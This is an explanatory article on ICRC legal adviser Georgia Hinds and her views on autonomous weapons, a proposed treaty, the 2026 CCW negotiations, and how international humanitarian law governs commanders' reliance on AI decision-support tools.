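# Georgia Hinds of the ICRC on autonomous weapons and military AI

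## Who is Georgia Hinds, and where has she spoken about AI in war?

Georgia Hinds is a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva, where she works on autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence and other new technologies of warfare. Since 2023 she has argued publicly for a treaty on autonomous weapons and for caution about AI that advises commanders. She has made this case in parts, across a few blog posts, panels and interviews.

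Hinds studied law and journalism at Griffith University and took a master's degree in international law at the Australian National University. Her ICRC staff profile, *Georgia Hinds*, lists work as a commercial solicitor in Brisbane, Sydney and Singapore, and as an adviser to the Australian Government on the law of war, human rights law and international criminal law. She was also a reservist officer in the Australian Army. Her government and army work came before her writing on how officers should treat the output of a computer. By February 2018 she was the ICRC's regional legal adviser for the Pacific (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2018). She also worked for the ICRC in the Philippines before taking her present job in Geneva.

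The ICRC describes itself as neutral, impartial and independent, with an exclusively humanitarian mandate that stems from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the treaties that protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians. Its staff work in countries at war and talk to the forces on every side. It has no power to prosecute anyone, but its lawyers study how the law applies to new weapons and make proposals to governments. In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to start negotiations on autonomous weapons at that year's review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they discuss the subject in Geneva.

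### The law behind her arguments

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Most of what Hinds says about AI is based on three of its rules, which a single attack can illustrate. Suppose an army's drone films a rocket launcher in a yard behind a bakery in an enemy-held town.

Distinction is the rule that a force may aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The launcher is a military objective, but the bakery and the people queuing outside it are not. The commander may not fire at them, or shell the whole block in the hope of hitting the launcher.

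Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but the law gives no formula for comparing the two. At eight in the morning, with forty people in the queue, a strike on a launcher that has run out of rockets would almost certainly break the rule. If the same launcher were about to fire on a field hospital, the military advantage of destroying it would be far greater.

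Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm, even when the attack would pass the other two tests. The commander has to check that the object under the tarpaulin is a launcher. If the bakery shuts at noon and the launcher isn't expected to move, the commander should wait. It may also be feasible to use a smaller warhead or give a warning.

These rules sit within a wider duty of constant care to spare civilians, which covers military operations in general, including searches, ground movements and the choice of a site for a base. Hinds (2024) points out in *A (Pre)cautionary Note About Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* that constant care and precautions are positive obligations, whereas other rules forbid something. An officer can obey a prohibition by holding fire, but has to act to meet a positive obligation, for example by sending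 a drone back for a better look.

Commanders must also base their decisions on information from all the sources reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who made a reasonable mistake on good information has a defence, unless they ignored a second source they could easily have consulted.

Emily Defina, another ICRC lawyer, wrote in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that such rules call for value judgements about the circumstances of a particular attack. In her view, humans must make these judgements, and numbers and technical indicators cannot replace them. The bakery case shows why one might think so, since the hard part is deciding how much forty lives weigh against one launcher, and better sensors would not help with that.

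None of the three rules mentions AI, but Hinds does not see this as a gap in the law. In a 2024 interview with SWI swissinfo.ch, *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons*, she called IHL "technology-neutral", meaning that its rules apply to any weapon and any way of fighting, with human commanders still responsible for respecting them. She still wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons to clarify how the existing rules apply to them.

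### A weapon that strikes and a program that advises

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the ICRC, explained on RCRC magazine's *Conflict Podcast* (2023) that a person switches the weapon on, and sensors and software then trigger the strike. The sensors and software look for what Davison calls a target profile, a description, in terms a machine can measure, of the kind of thing the weapon will hit.

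An AI decision-support system is a computer tool that uses AI to gather or analyse data, and sometimes to recommend action, for people who decide on the use of force. It can be separate from any weapon.

In the first case of the bakery example, a soldier launches a weapon over the town at dawn. Its target profile for rocket launchers consists of a certain outline and heat signature. At eight o'clock a truck in the yard matches the profile, and the weapon dives on it. The soldier chose the area, the hours and the type of target, but nobody chose this particular truck or looked at the queue.

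In the second case, a program sorts through drone video and intercepted radio traffic and marks the truck on an officer's screen as a probable launcher. The officer can watch the video, ask for a second source, notice the queue and leave the truck alone.

People have the same legal duties in both cases but must meet them at different times. Whoever launches the autonomous weapon can only predict the conditions, yet must be satisfied in advance that every strike the profile might trigger would be lawful. The officer at the screen can judge each strike separately, if there is enough time. In the symposium post, Hinds writes that decision-support tools do not make decisions but can significantly influence the people who do.

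The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention AI. It can cover a weapon with a simple pre-programmed sensor trigger as well as one that runs on machine learning. It excludes software that only proposes targets, no matter how many it proposes or how quickly an officer approves them. A treaty built on that definition would therefore leave decision-support systems to existing law. Hinds also treats the two separately, asking states for new binding rules on autonomous weapons but mostly explaining what existing law already requires of people who use decision-support systems.

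Hinds told SWI swissinfo.ch that armed forces are bringing AI into at least three areas: cyber and information operations, including deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings that look real; weapon systems, where AI partly or fully controls functions such as selecting a target or launching a strike; and tools that inform military decisions. Some of these tools model a weapon's effects, and newer ones recommend targets or courses of action. Hinds has said little publicly about deepfakes, and her posts and talks deal almost entirely with weapons and decision tools. In the same interview, she said that physical robots were progressing more slowly than AI, and that the less visible advances in AI were the immediate concern.

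### Her public appearances

Her main public contributions on the subject, in order of date, are these:

- 24 October 2023, a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog. Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of war*, examined the claims that AI advice will protect civilians and speed up command. Ruben Stewart is an ICRC military adviser and a former New Zealand Army officer. The audio version, the ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (2023), runs to eighteen and a half minutes, and Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war* is a reprint on a military blog.
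- 4 April 2024, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, for its symposium on military AI and the law of armed conflict. Hinds wrote it alone, on what the duties of care and precaution mean for decision-support systems.
- 14 May 2024, a panel at ICRC headquarters in Geneva, before an audience in the room and online, to launch two reports on AI in military decision-making. The ICRC hosted it with the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights.
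- Late May 2024, the interview with SWI swissinfo.ch, part of the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation, on the sidelines of the UN's "AI for Good" conference in Geneva. It dealt mainly with the case for a treaty.
- 3 July 2026, a panel on unmanned systems at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, which the ICRC convened with Tsinghua University's Institute of International Relations. By the account of the ICRC (2026), Hinds said that IHL fully applies to such systems and warned against assuming that they make attacks more precise.

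The Beijing panel brought Hinds together with the kind of people she has to persuade. She sat beside Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, and Senior Colonel Fang Yong of China's Academy of Military Science, who described unmanned systems as an emerging core military capability and also warned of escalation and nuclear miscalculation. More than a hundred people attended, including diplomats and military researchers.

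Hinds spoke at the launch of two reports. The ICRC's event record, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (2024), credits the first to the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, who based it on two expert workshops held in November 2022, and the second to the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. SWI swissinfo.ch was therefore imprecise when it introduced its interview with Hinds by saying she had published two new reports that month.

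Few recordings of Hinds speaking are public. The fullest is of the launch, which lasted an hour and a quarter and had five other speakers. Podcasts that cover the ICRC's views more often feature her colleagues, including Davison and Laurent Gisel, the head of the ICRC's Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit. Gisel was the guest on *AI, War and International Humanitarian Law*, from the UN University's policy research centre (UNU-CPR). SWI swissinfo.ch's Inside Geneva podcast also has an episode on autonomous weapons, *new wars, new weapons and the Geneva Conventions*, but the speakers named on its page are Sai Bourothu of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

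### What her position allows her to say

In spring 2024 journalists reported that the Israeli army had used AI software called Lavender to identify up to 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. According to SWI swissinfo.ch's summary of the reports, Israeli intelligence sources spoke of a 10 per cent margin of error and permission to kill between 15 and 300 civilians for each Hamas target, depending on the target's rank. The interviewer asked Hinds what she thought of this and how anyone could hold countries to account when no law exists.

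Hinds declined to answer the first question. She told SWI swissinfo.ch that the ICRC is neutral and generally does not comment in public on specific uses of weapons or tools in ongoing conflicts, but raises them in a "confidential, bilateral dialogue" with the parties. She rejected the premise of the second question, saying that no situation in armed conflict is without law. If a military had used an AI system in an attack, she said, one could ask whether it was reasonable for the commander to rely on the system's output, and whether they took all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm.

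Those questions apply directly to the reported figures. A commander who knows that one identification in ten is wrong has a strong reason to check each one before an attack. A standing allowance of civilian deaths, set according to the target's rank, is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a judgement about each attack. Hinds supplied the test but drew neither conclusion herself.

This reserve is practical, because the ICRC needs the consent of armed forces to reach the prisoners they hold and the civilians in territory they control, and it can lose that access if it accuses them publicly. As a result, Hinds's silence about a particular system does not indicate approval or disapproval, and outsiders cannot check what the ICRC tells an army in private.

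Hinds is most reserved about ongoing wars. In the 2023 post, Stewart and Hinds discuss by name an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 and the American Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. In the symposium post, Hinds mentions reports of AI-enabled targeting in "contemporary conflicts" but does not name the forces involved.

Hinds speaks for the ICRC in some of these sources and for herself in others. In the interview she says "we" and "our assessment", and she is giving the ICRC's position. The symposium post carries a notice that its views are hers alone and do not commit the ICRC or her previous employers, and she cites the ICRC's conclusions there much as she cites other people's. An argument that appears only in that post is therefore her own. Hinds and Stewart wrote the 2023 post together, so it is as much Stewart's as hers. The ICRC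 published her Beijing remarks as a two-sentence paraphrase, so the wording is the ICRC's.

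## What new rules on autonomous weapons does she want, and why?

Hinds wants a binding treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. She described the proposal to SWI swissinfo.ch in May 2024 and gave 2026 as the deadline. The treaty would ban unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot control, for instance because the machine "learns" on its own. It would also ban weapons that directly target people. Armies could keep all other autonomous weapons, under strict limits on design and use. She said the aim was to preserve human control over the use of force and so protect combatants as well as civilians.

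The ICRC has called for such rules since 2021. Its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, sets out the details.

### What the treaty would ban and what it would limit

A weapon counts as unpredictable if its user cannot understand, predict and explain how it works and what it will do, whether because of its design or the circumstances. The ICRC considers using such a weapon equivalent to firing blind. The user needs only a reasonable degree of certainty, but it must cover the sensors, the target profile and the ways the weapon might fail. The ICRC doubts that swarms of drones could meet this standard, because drones that react to one another can behave in ways nobody planned.

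The position paper is less clear about software that is trained by machine learning and then frozen before launch. In one passage the ICRC objects to weapons whose functioning changes after an attack has begun, but the paper's closing list of examples names weapons that incorporate machine learning, without that qualification. A ban on all weapons that incorporate machine learning would cover many that recognise targets in camera images.

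In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC proposed wording for the ban on targeting people. States would agree never to develop or use a weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the description of an anti-personnel mine, which the ICRC regards as a rudimentary autonomous weapon.

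For the weapons that remain, the most important restriction is on targets. Armies could use them only against military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. A hotel full of troops or a truck requisitioned to carry soldiers can also be a lawful target, but only while the military use lasts, and a weapon launched an hour earlier can't reliably detect whether that use has ended. The treaty would also limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike, and would confine it to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off. If that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

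Each limit reduces the number of situations a commander has to think through before launch. People can therefore keep control of the weapon without approving every shot. They decide beforehand what it may hit, where and for how long, then watch it and stop it if something changes.

Three cases show where the lines fall.

A warship's missile defence is the easiest case. Its radar detects an incoming missile and its gun fires automatically, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. The missile is a military objective by nature, the sea around the ship is usually empty, and an operator can cancel the engagement. The treaty would allow this use. If the crew left the same gun on automatic in a harbour, next to a passenger ferry, they would break the treaty's limit on where militaries may use such weapons.

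A drone that hunts tanks would also be legal, but only within narrow bounds. Although there are people inside the tank, the drone reacts to the vehicle, so the ban on targeting people doesn't apply. An army could send it over an empty stretch of the front for an hour with an operator watching. It could not send it over a town, or widen the target profile to include utility trucks, which fleeing families also drive. But much of the ICRC's case against targeting people concerns soldiers who surrender, and a tank crew can surrender too. A drone that looks for the outline of a tank will not detect an open hatch and raised hands, so the crew's protection would depend on the operator. The ICRC accepts that difficulties remain even with the weapons it would permit.

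Under the rules Hinds wants, an autonomous drone that targets people would be illegal everywhere, even if the nearest civilian were a hundred kilometres away or an operator were watching the whole time.

### Why existing law is not enough

Hinds told SWI swissinfo.ch that "there is no regulatory gap" because IHL is technology-neutral, and the states in the CCW reaffirmed in 2019 that it covers autonomous weapons. This seems to weaken her case for new rules, so she has to explain why they are worth years of negotiation.

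Hinds first explains that the law's duties fall on human beings. The ICRC insists that a person always decides to launch the attack, although some supporters of these weapons describe them as making decisions. With an autonomous weapon, that person has to judge every possible strike in advance, as in the bakery example.

A military lawyer could object that this is too strict, since no commander can guarantee where every shell lands, and commanders are legally judged only on what they could reasonably expect. The ICRC's wording supports both a strict reading and a milder one. The ICRC wants "any and all possible strikes" to be lawful, but it asks users to allow only for reasonably foreseeable changes. Even on the milder reading, a weapon that patrols above a busy road all day would be hard to justify, because traffic is foreseeable.

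States also disagree about what the law requires, for example over what counts as an attack. Suppose an army sends ten autonomous drones against ten radars, and expects civilians to die near one of the radars. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must weigh those deaths against the loss of that one radar. If the ten strikes form one attack, the commander can weigh the deaths against the advantage of opening a gap in the enemy's air defences, and may reach the opposite answer. Several states, including the United States, Britain and France, emphasise the advantage of the attack as a whole. The ICRC would treat each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it accepts that in a coordinated operation like this one the commander may consider what each strike contributes to the larger aim.

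Hinds wants a treaty that would clarify the law for the companies and engineers who build autonomous weapons, as well as for armies. Designers have to decide on the target profile and the off switch long before any commander sees the weapon.

Some governments think existing law is enough. Russia has long taken this position in the Geneva talks, and the ICRC gives it some support in its own position paper, writing that a rigorous legal review, the check a state carries out before it adopts a new weapon, should already produce many of the limits the ICRC proposes. Better reviews, which a sceptic might suggest instead of new rules, would not resolve the disagreement about the ten drones, because each state reviews its own weapons by its own reading of the law. The United States and Israel also never ratified the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty that expressly requires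 reviews, so it doesn't bind them.

In the interview, Hinds presented the new rules mainly as guidance on how existing law applies, but the ICRC acknowledged in its August 2026 working paper that some of them would strengthen the law "beyond existing IHL". One of these is the restriction to military objectives by nature. Existing law allows a commander to attack a hotel while troops are using it, and a government could accept everything Hinds says about clarity and still refuse to give up that option.

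The ICRC cites precedent for these additions. States restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and in 1997 most of them banned anti-personnel mines. States also banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Mines are the closer parallel because they too go off without anyone choosing the victim. The laser ban is a more doubtful parallel because weapons are easier to give up before armies come to rely on them, and several major militaries are already investing heavily in autonomy.

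Another objection is that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Machines don't panic or take revenge, and they might hit what they aim at more often than frightened soldiers do. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC's June 2026 paper, answers that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This is weak evidence about autonomy, because commanders can devastate a city with precise weapons if they fire enough of them, and nobody knows how the same wars would have gone without the technology.

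A better answer for her side is that accuracy helps only if the target is the right one, and a weapon that strikes whatever matches its profile can accurately hit the wrong truck. The treaty would also still allow the uses in which autonomy most plausibly saves lives, such as shooting down missiles. But it would ban a machine that could tell fighters from civilians better than a soldier can, if one were ever built.

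### Two cases against machines that target people

That hypothetical machine separates the legal case for the ban from the ethical one.

The legal case is that a person's status can change in seconds and depends on context that sensors miss. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. Even people disagree about some signals. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps their protection from attack, but one who takes them to help the enemy loses it while they are taking part in the fighting, and the two thefts may look identical. The ICRC adds that an army that released large numbers of drones unable to recognise surrender or injury might violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be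 no survivors.

For these reasons, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. That judgement depends on what machines can do. If a future weapon recognised surrender more reliably than infantry do, much of the legal case against such weapons would no longer hold.

The ethical argument for the ban is that nobody should die because a machine matched them to a pattern, even if the match was correct and the death lawful. The ICRC left ethics out of the analysis in its December 2025 paper and referred readers to earlier work, but it still gave ethical unacceptability as one of the two reasons for the ban. In June 2026 it described the dilemma as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". This is in tension with its legal argument, in which a human always makes the decision to attack,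 but the two can be reconciled. The ethical objection is that although the commander decides to attack, no human decides that this particular person should die.

*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, adds an argument from fairness. Its writer, who has humanitarian experience in the Global South, warns that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build such weapons or resist them. Better sensors would not solve this problem either. Hinds herself mentioned ethical concerns in the interview as one reason for new rules but didn't develop them.

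### Are armies already using these weapons?

In May 2024, SWI swissinfo.ch asked Hinds whether humankind was losing control over its weapons. She said the loss of human control was one of the ICRC's key concerns. But the ICRC's assessment at the time was that armed forces still piloted their weapons remotely or kept oversight of them, even when the makers advertised drones as able to operate autonomously. In its June 2026 paper, the ICRC said autonomous weapons were "already a reality" and "spreading fast".

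The two statements are compatible, because a weapon can be autonomous and still have a human supervisor. The ICRC's definition includes landmines, ships' missile defences, systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. Armies have used such weapons for years. In December 2025 the ICRC reported that a person supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time and that most operated only where there were no civilians, which is close to what Hinds had said. The ICRC has changed its emphasis more than its account of the facts, although it does describe a trend towards looser limits on what the weapons target and where they operate, and towards more AI in targeting.

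Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target human beings directly, which is the use that people fear most. The experts were evidently not counting mines. Such use would also be hard to confirm, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or the software chose the target. Hinds described oversight of most systems in 2024, so there could still be exceptions that nobody outside the armies concerned has been able to prove.

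The ICRC wants autonomous weapons that target people to be banned before armies adopt them. The lack of confirmed cases suggests there is still time, but opponents can also cite it to argue that the danger is hypothetical.

### What became of the 2026 deadline

The deadline came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric. On 5 October 2023, they called on world leaders to open negotiations on a binding treaty and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. Hinds repeated the date seven months later and said that a clear majority of states favoured binding rules and that the ICRC was optimistic.

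She was right about the majority. Schwarz and Dorsey, who study the subject and support a treaty, report that 156 states voted in November 2025 for a UN General Assembly resolution that drew attention to the dangers of autonomous weapons. But voting for such a resolution doesn't commit a state to a treaty, and the detailed work was going on in the CCW, where any of the 128 member states can block a decision.

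The treaty was supposed to be finished in 2026, but by June of that year the ICRC was asking for less. It wanted states to strengthen the draft text that a group of government experts had been preparing, reaffirm through the General Assembly that negotiations were urgent, and launch those negotiations at the CCW's review conference in November.

The July draft was weakest on the matter the ICRC cared about most. It contained no ban on weapons that target people, and it dropped an earlier provision restricting targets to military objectives by nature. It did prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and it set out requirements for testing and for human judgement and control. In August the ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, but warned that the omissions significantly undermined it and proposed wording to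 fill both gaps. The ICRC presumably thought it better to seek the bans during negotiations than to have no negotiations at all.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August. "This year must mark a turning point," they wrote in a statement quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross call for international rules*. The expert group adopted its report in September. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty and covers the talks for a newsletter on the laws of war, thought the report had been heavily watered down by then.

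The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

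Russia's reported grounds were largely procedural. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Earlier in the week, Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text alongside Russia, but he doesn't report any argument it made. According to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, around 100 countries favour binding rules, while big arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them.

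The agreement gives states two years and leaves open whether the result will be binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse". Løvold is more critical, because the opponents keep a veto over any later step towards binding rules in the CCW.

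The treaty Hinds called for will not exist by the end of 2026, and states have not agreed to negotiate it. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took that route and got a treaty in 1997, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could include the ban on targeting people, because opposing states would have no veto, but it would not bind states that did not join.

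## Does she think AI can make war safer for civilians?

Hinds thinks AI can help protect civilians in some tasks, if armies choose the tasks carefully and check the results. She doubts the larger claim that new technology makes war more humane. When SWI swissinfo.ch asked her about this in 2024, she said people had made similar claims about chemical weapons and drones, "and yet we continue to see large-scale suffering".

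After the First World War, some defenders of poison gas did argue that it was kinder than high explosive because it killed a smaller share of the soldiers it injured. Armed drones are the closer comparison, since their supporters, like those of AI, promised commanders a longer and clearer view of the target. These examples are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't prove that AI will disappoint as well. Suffering can continue in a war even if a particular weapon reduces it, and Hinds gave no figures. She thinks war becomes more humane when armies prioritize obeying IHL, with the specific aim of protecting civilians.

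Her warning in Beijing about the precision of unmanned systems reflected the same doubt. According to the ICRC, she added that drones carrying heavy explosives continue to cause severe civilian harm in populated areas. Even if a drone hits the launcher behind the bakery exactly, a large warhead may still kill people in the queue. An accurate weapon lets a commander choose a smaller warhead, because it no longer has to make up for a near miss, but civilians benefit only if the commander does so.

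The ICRC's own statements are both more hopeful and bleaker than hers. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) says that decision-support systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI says that new technologies of warfare "often increase risks and cause significant harm". Both can be true, since the first statement is about what the tools could do and the second is about what happens in practice, but the *Frequently asked questions* gives no cases to support the second.

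### A duty to find out

In her April 2024 post, Hinds is more open than elsewhere to the idea that AI can make war safer for civilians. She starts from the duty of constant care, which is an obligation of conduct. Compliance depends on what an army did to reduce the risk to civilians, so an army can breach the duty even if nobody gets hurt. The duty also requires commanders to actively seek relevant information that is reasonably available, and many military manuals tell them to obtain the "best possible intelligence". Hinds cites Australia's 1994 manual for the view that this includes where civilians are concentrated and which important civilian objects are nearby.

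In a city, there may be far more of this information than a headquarters can review. Before a strike on the launcher, officers might have two days of drone video, satellite pictures and hundreds of posts by residents about which shops have bread. A decision-support system could review it all and report that a queue forms at seven and disperses by noon. Hinds considers it "entirely possible" that such tools would help armies meet their obligations. She notes that the ICRC already recommends searching open sources, including the internet, for signs of civilians in urban warfare.

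She also reports a stronger argument, that the law might require an army to use AI. An army doesn't have to own sophisticated means of reconnaissance, but it must take every feasible precaution, and what is feasible depends partly on its equipment. If it has a tool that could show where the civilians are, and has time to use it, then not using it means failing to take a feasible precaution.

Hinds doesn't say whether she accepts this argument. It would place heavier duties on well-equipped armies, and in theory it would give an army a reason not to buy the tool. It would also count against an army that uses image-recognition software to find launchers in a town but never to find civilians queuing for bread. Even so, an army with a duty to consult a program wouldn't have to act on its output, and the duty could hardly arise if the program were unreliable for the task.

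Hinds herself puts more weight on designing tools specifically to protect civilians. She argues that because the duties of constant care and precautions require armies to act, armies should consider building such tools and the datasets they need. The ICRC later gave examples, such as software that tracks civilians' movements and alerts nearby forces, or software that recognises the emblems on protected buildings and vehicles.

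### Good data and a clear goal

An army has to ask whether a tool suits the task before using it. Hinds says automation works best with good data and a clear goal, and that lacking either can lead to disaster.

Modelling a weapon's blast is one of the more suitable tasks for AI. It is part of what armies call weaponeering, which means choosing a weapon and how to use it to produce a particular effect. The goal is clear, since the model only has to estimate how far the pressure and fragments will travel, and armies have plenty of data from tests and simulations. Some armies already use such software, though they need another source for the number of people in a building. If the software shows that a smaller warhead would destroy the launcher and leave the bakery standing, the commander has a strong legal reason to use the smaller one.

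Predicting what an enemy will do is harder. Even when the question is clear, such as whether a battalion will cross a river tonight, the data are poor. An army has better records of its own behaviour than of its enemy's, and the enemy is trying to mislead it. The ICRC adds that training data can quickly lose their value once a war begins, because both sides keep changing their tactics.

Inferring the purpose of a person's act lacks a clear goal, however good the pictures are. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe. A camera can record the digging, but someone has to decide what counts as evidence of his purpose, and developers can decide badly. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe a system whose programmers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy fighter, although migrant workers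 use them too. Another system might classify groups of armed men as targets where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate.

Hinds also warns that a tool that works in one war may fail in another, or in a different part of the same war. General-purpose models have become far more adaptable since she wrote that, but they still aren't reliable at identifying targets. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in simulated targeting trials run by the evaluation company Vals AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 classed a primary school in Iran as a military target between 69 and 72 per cent of the time. A simulation can't show how often officers would have caught the mistake.

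In its 2025 recommendations, the ICRC says users should first ask Hinds's question, whether to use AI at all, before deciding how to use it. The ICRC would also limit each tool to tasks for which it has been rigorously tested, and keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

### The no-strike list

Hinds's best example of how data can mislead is the no-strike list, a database of places that an army's forces must not attack. It involves no AI. Suppose the list for the bakery's town includes the hospital, the museum and the waterworks. An officer who finds a proposed target on the list has good reason to stop. But the bakery and the block of flats across the road aren't on it, so the officer could wrongly assume that they may be attacked.

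The officer may not attack the flats just because they are missing from the no-strike list. Such a list usually contains only objects that have special protection in law or that the army has restricted as a matter of policy, so most civilian objects, including nearly every home and shop, will never appear on it. The list may also be out of date. It may omit a school that doctors moved their patients into last week, or include a building whose use has changed. Being on the list helps to show that an object is protected. But the law treats everything that isn't a military objective as civilian, so the officer needs positive evidence that the flats are a military objective before attacking them.

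The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a program detects no civilians near the launcher, that is weak evidence that a strike is safe, because there may be civilians it can't recognise. Bruun and Bo give the example of people in wheelchairs, whom a system may miss if its training data included too few of them.

The error is also harder to find with AI. A no-strike list generally draws on a limited number of databases, and an officer can ask who updated it and when. An AI system may use so many datasets that its user cannot verify them all. Hinds wants users to know at least which datasets the system uses, how current they are and how much weight each carries in the result. Some data, such as the no-strike list, should override the rest by default, and commanders may sometimes need expert advice about the other data.

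An army can easily run the no-strike list as a separate check on the targets a model proposes. Working out how much weight a machine-learning model gave to particular photographs is much harder, and may be impossible for an officer in the field. In that case, Hinds recommends checking the output against something else.

### When a commander may trust the output

Under the law, a commander's judgment must be reasonable but need not be correct. Hinds thinks it unlikely that a commander could reasonably rely on the output of one AI system alone, especially in deliberate targeting, where staff plan a strike in advance and have time to consult other sources. Armed forces say they already cross-check intelligence when they verify targets, and she wants them to do the same with AI output.

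Ideally, the second source should be of a different kind from the first. If two programs find a launcher in the same drone video, the officer has learned little from the second, because both may have mistaken the same drainpipe for a rocket tube. A scout on the ground can also be wrong, but probably for a different reason.

Suppose a commander destroys the truck because a program identified it as a launcher, but it was actually delivering flour. The program's output counts in the commander's favour, but an investigator would also ask what other information was reasonably available. If a drone was overhead and the strike could have waited ten minutes, the mistake was probably unreasonable. If rockets were landing on the commander's own troops and no other source was available, relying on the program might have been reasonable. Hinds's approach has a practical advantage, since investigators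 can examine the commander's conduct even if nobody can explain how the program reached its answer.

An explanation would still help them. In *AI and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, Davidovic (2025) distinguishes two ways civilians might be wrongly killed. A program may mistake a civilian for a fighter, so that the officer acts on false facts. Or it may identify the civilian correctly, and then the program or the officer misjudges whether the attack can go ahead. Davidovic, a research fellow at the US Naval Academy, would allow only algorithms that people can explain well enough to tell these cases apart. Hinds asks commanders to take the lack of explanation into account and check more carefully. She doesn't say who should answer for the deaths if the commander made every reasonable check and the software was at fault.

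A 2026 strike shows how much her test depends on facts outsiders may not have. On 28 February a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) attributes the strike to the United States and puts the death toll at 123. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven, an American AI targeting system, had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. For Hinds, an inquiry would also have to establish how old the imagery was and what else that person could have checked. The Pentagon had still not published its findings.

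### Estimating the harm that comes later

Supporters of military AI often say it is more objective and less emotional than human decision-makers. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) calls such claims "increasingly detached from reality". A narrower argument, about the harm that follows an attack days or weeks later, is harder to dismiss. Commanders must consider this harm but often struggle to estimate it.

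*Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), a post on the ICRC's blog by an independent legal researcher, gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both an army and a city. Officers know that an attack will cause a blackout, but without a model they can only guess how long it will last and whom it will affect. Software that models the grid and the services that depend on it could estimate the duration, map the affected districts and project the effects on hospitals and the water supply. Energy companies already use comparable tools to anticipate cascading failures. If the model predicted that two hospitals would lose water for nine days, the commander might look for another way to cut power to the army.

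Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that commanders must exhaust their duties of constant care and precaution before and during any proportionality assessment. Commanders should therefore use the nine-day estimate to look for alternatives before weighing it against the military advantage.

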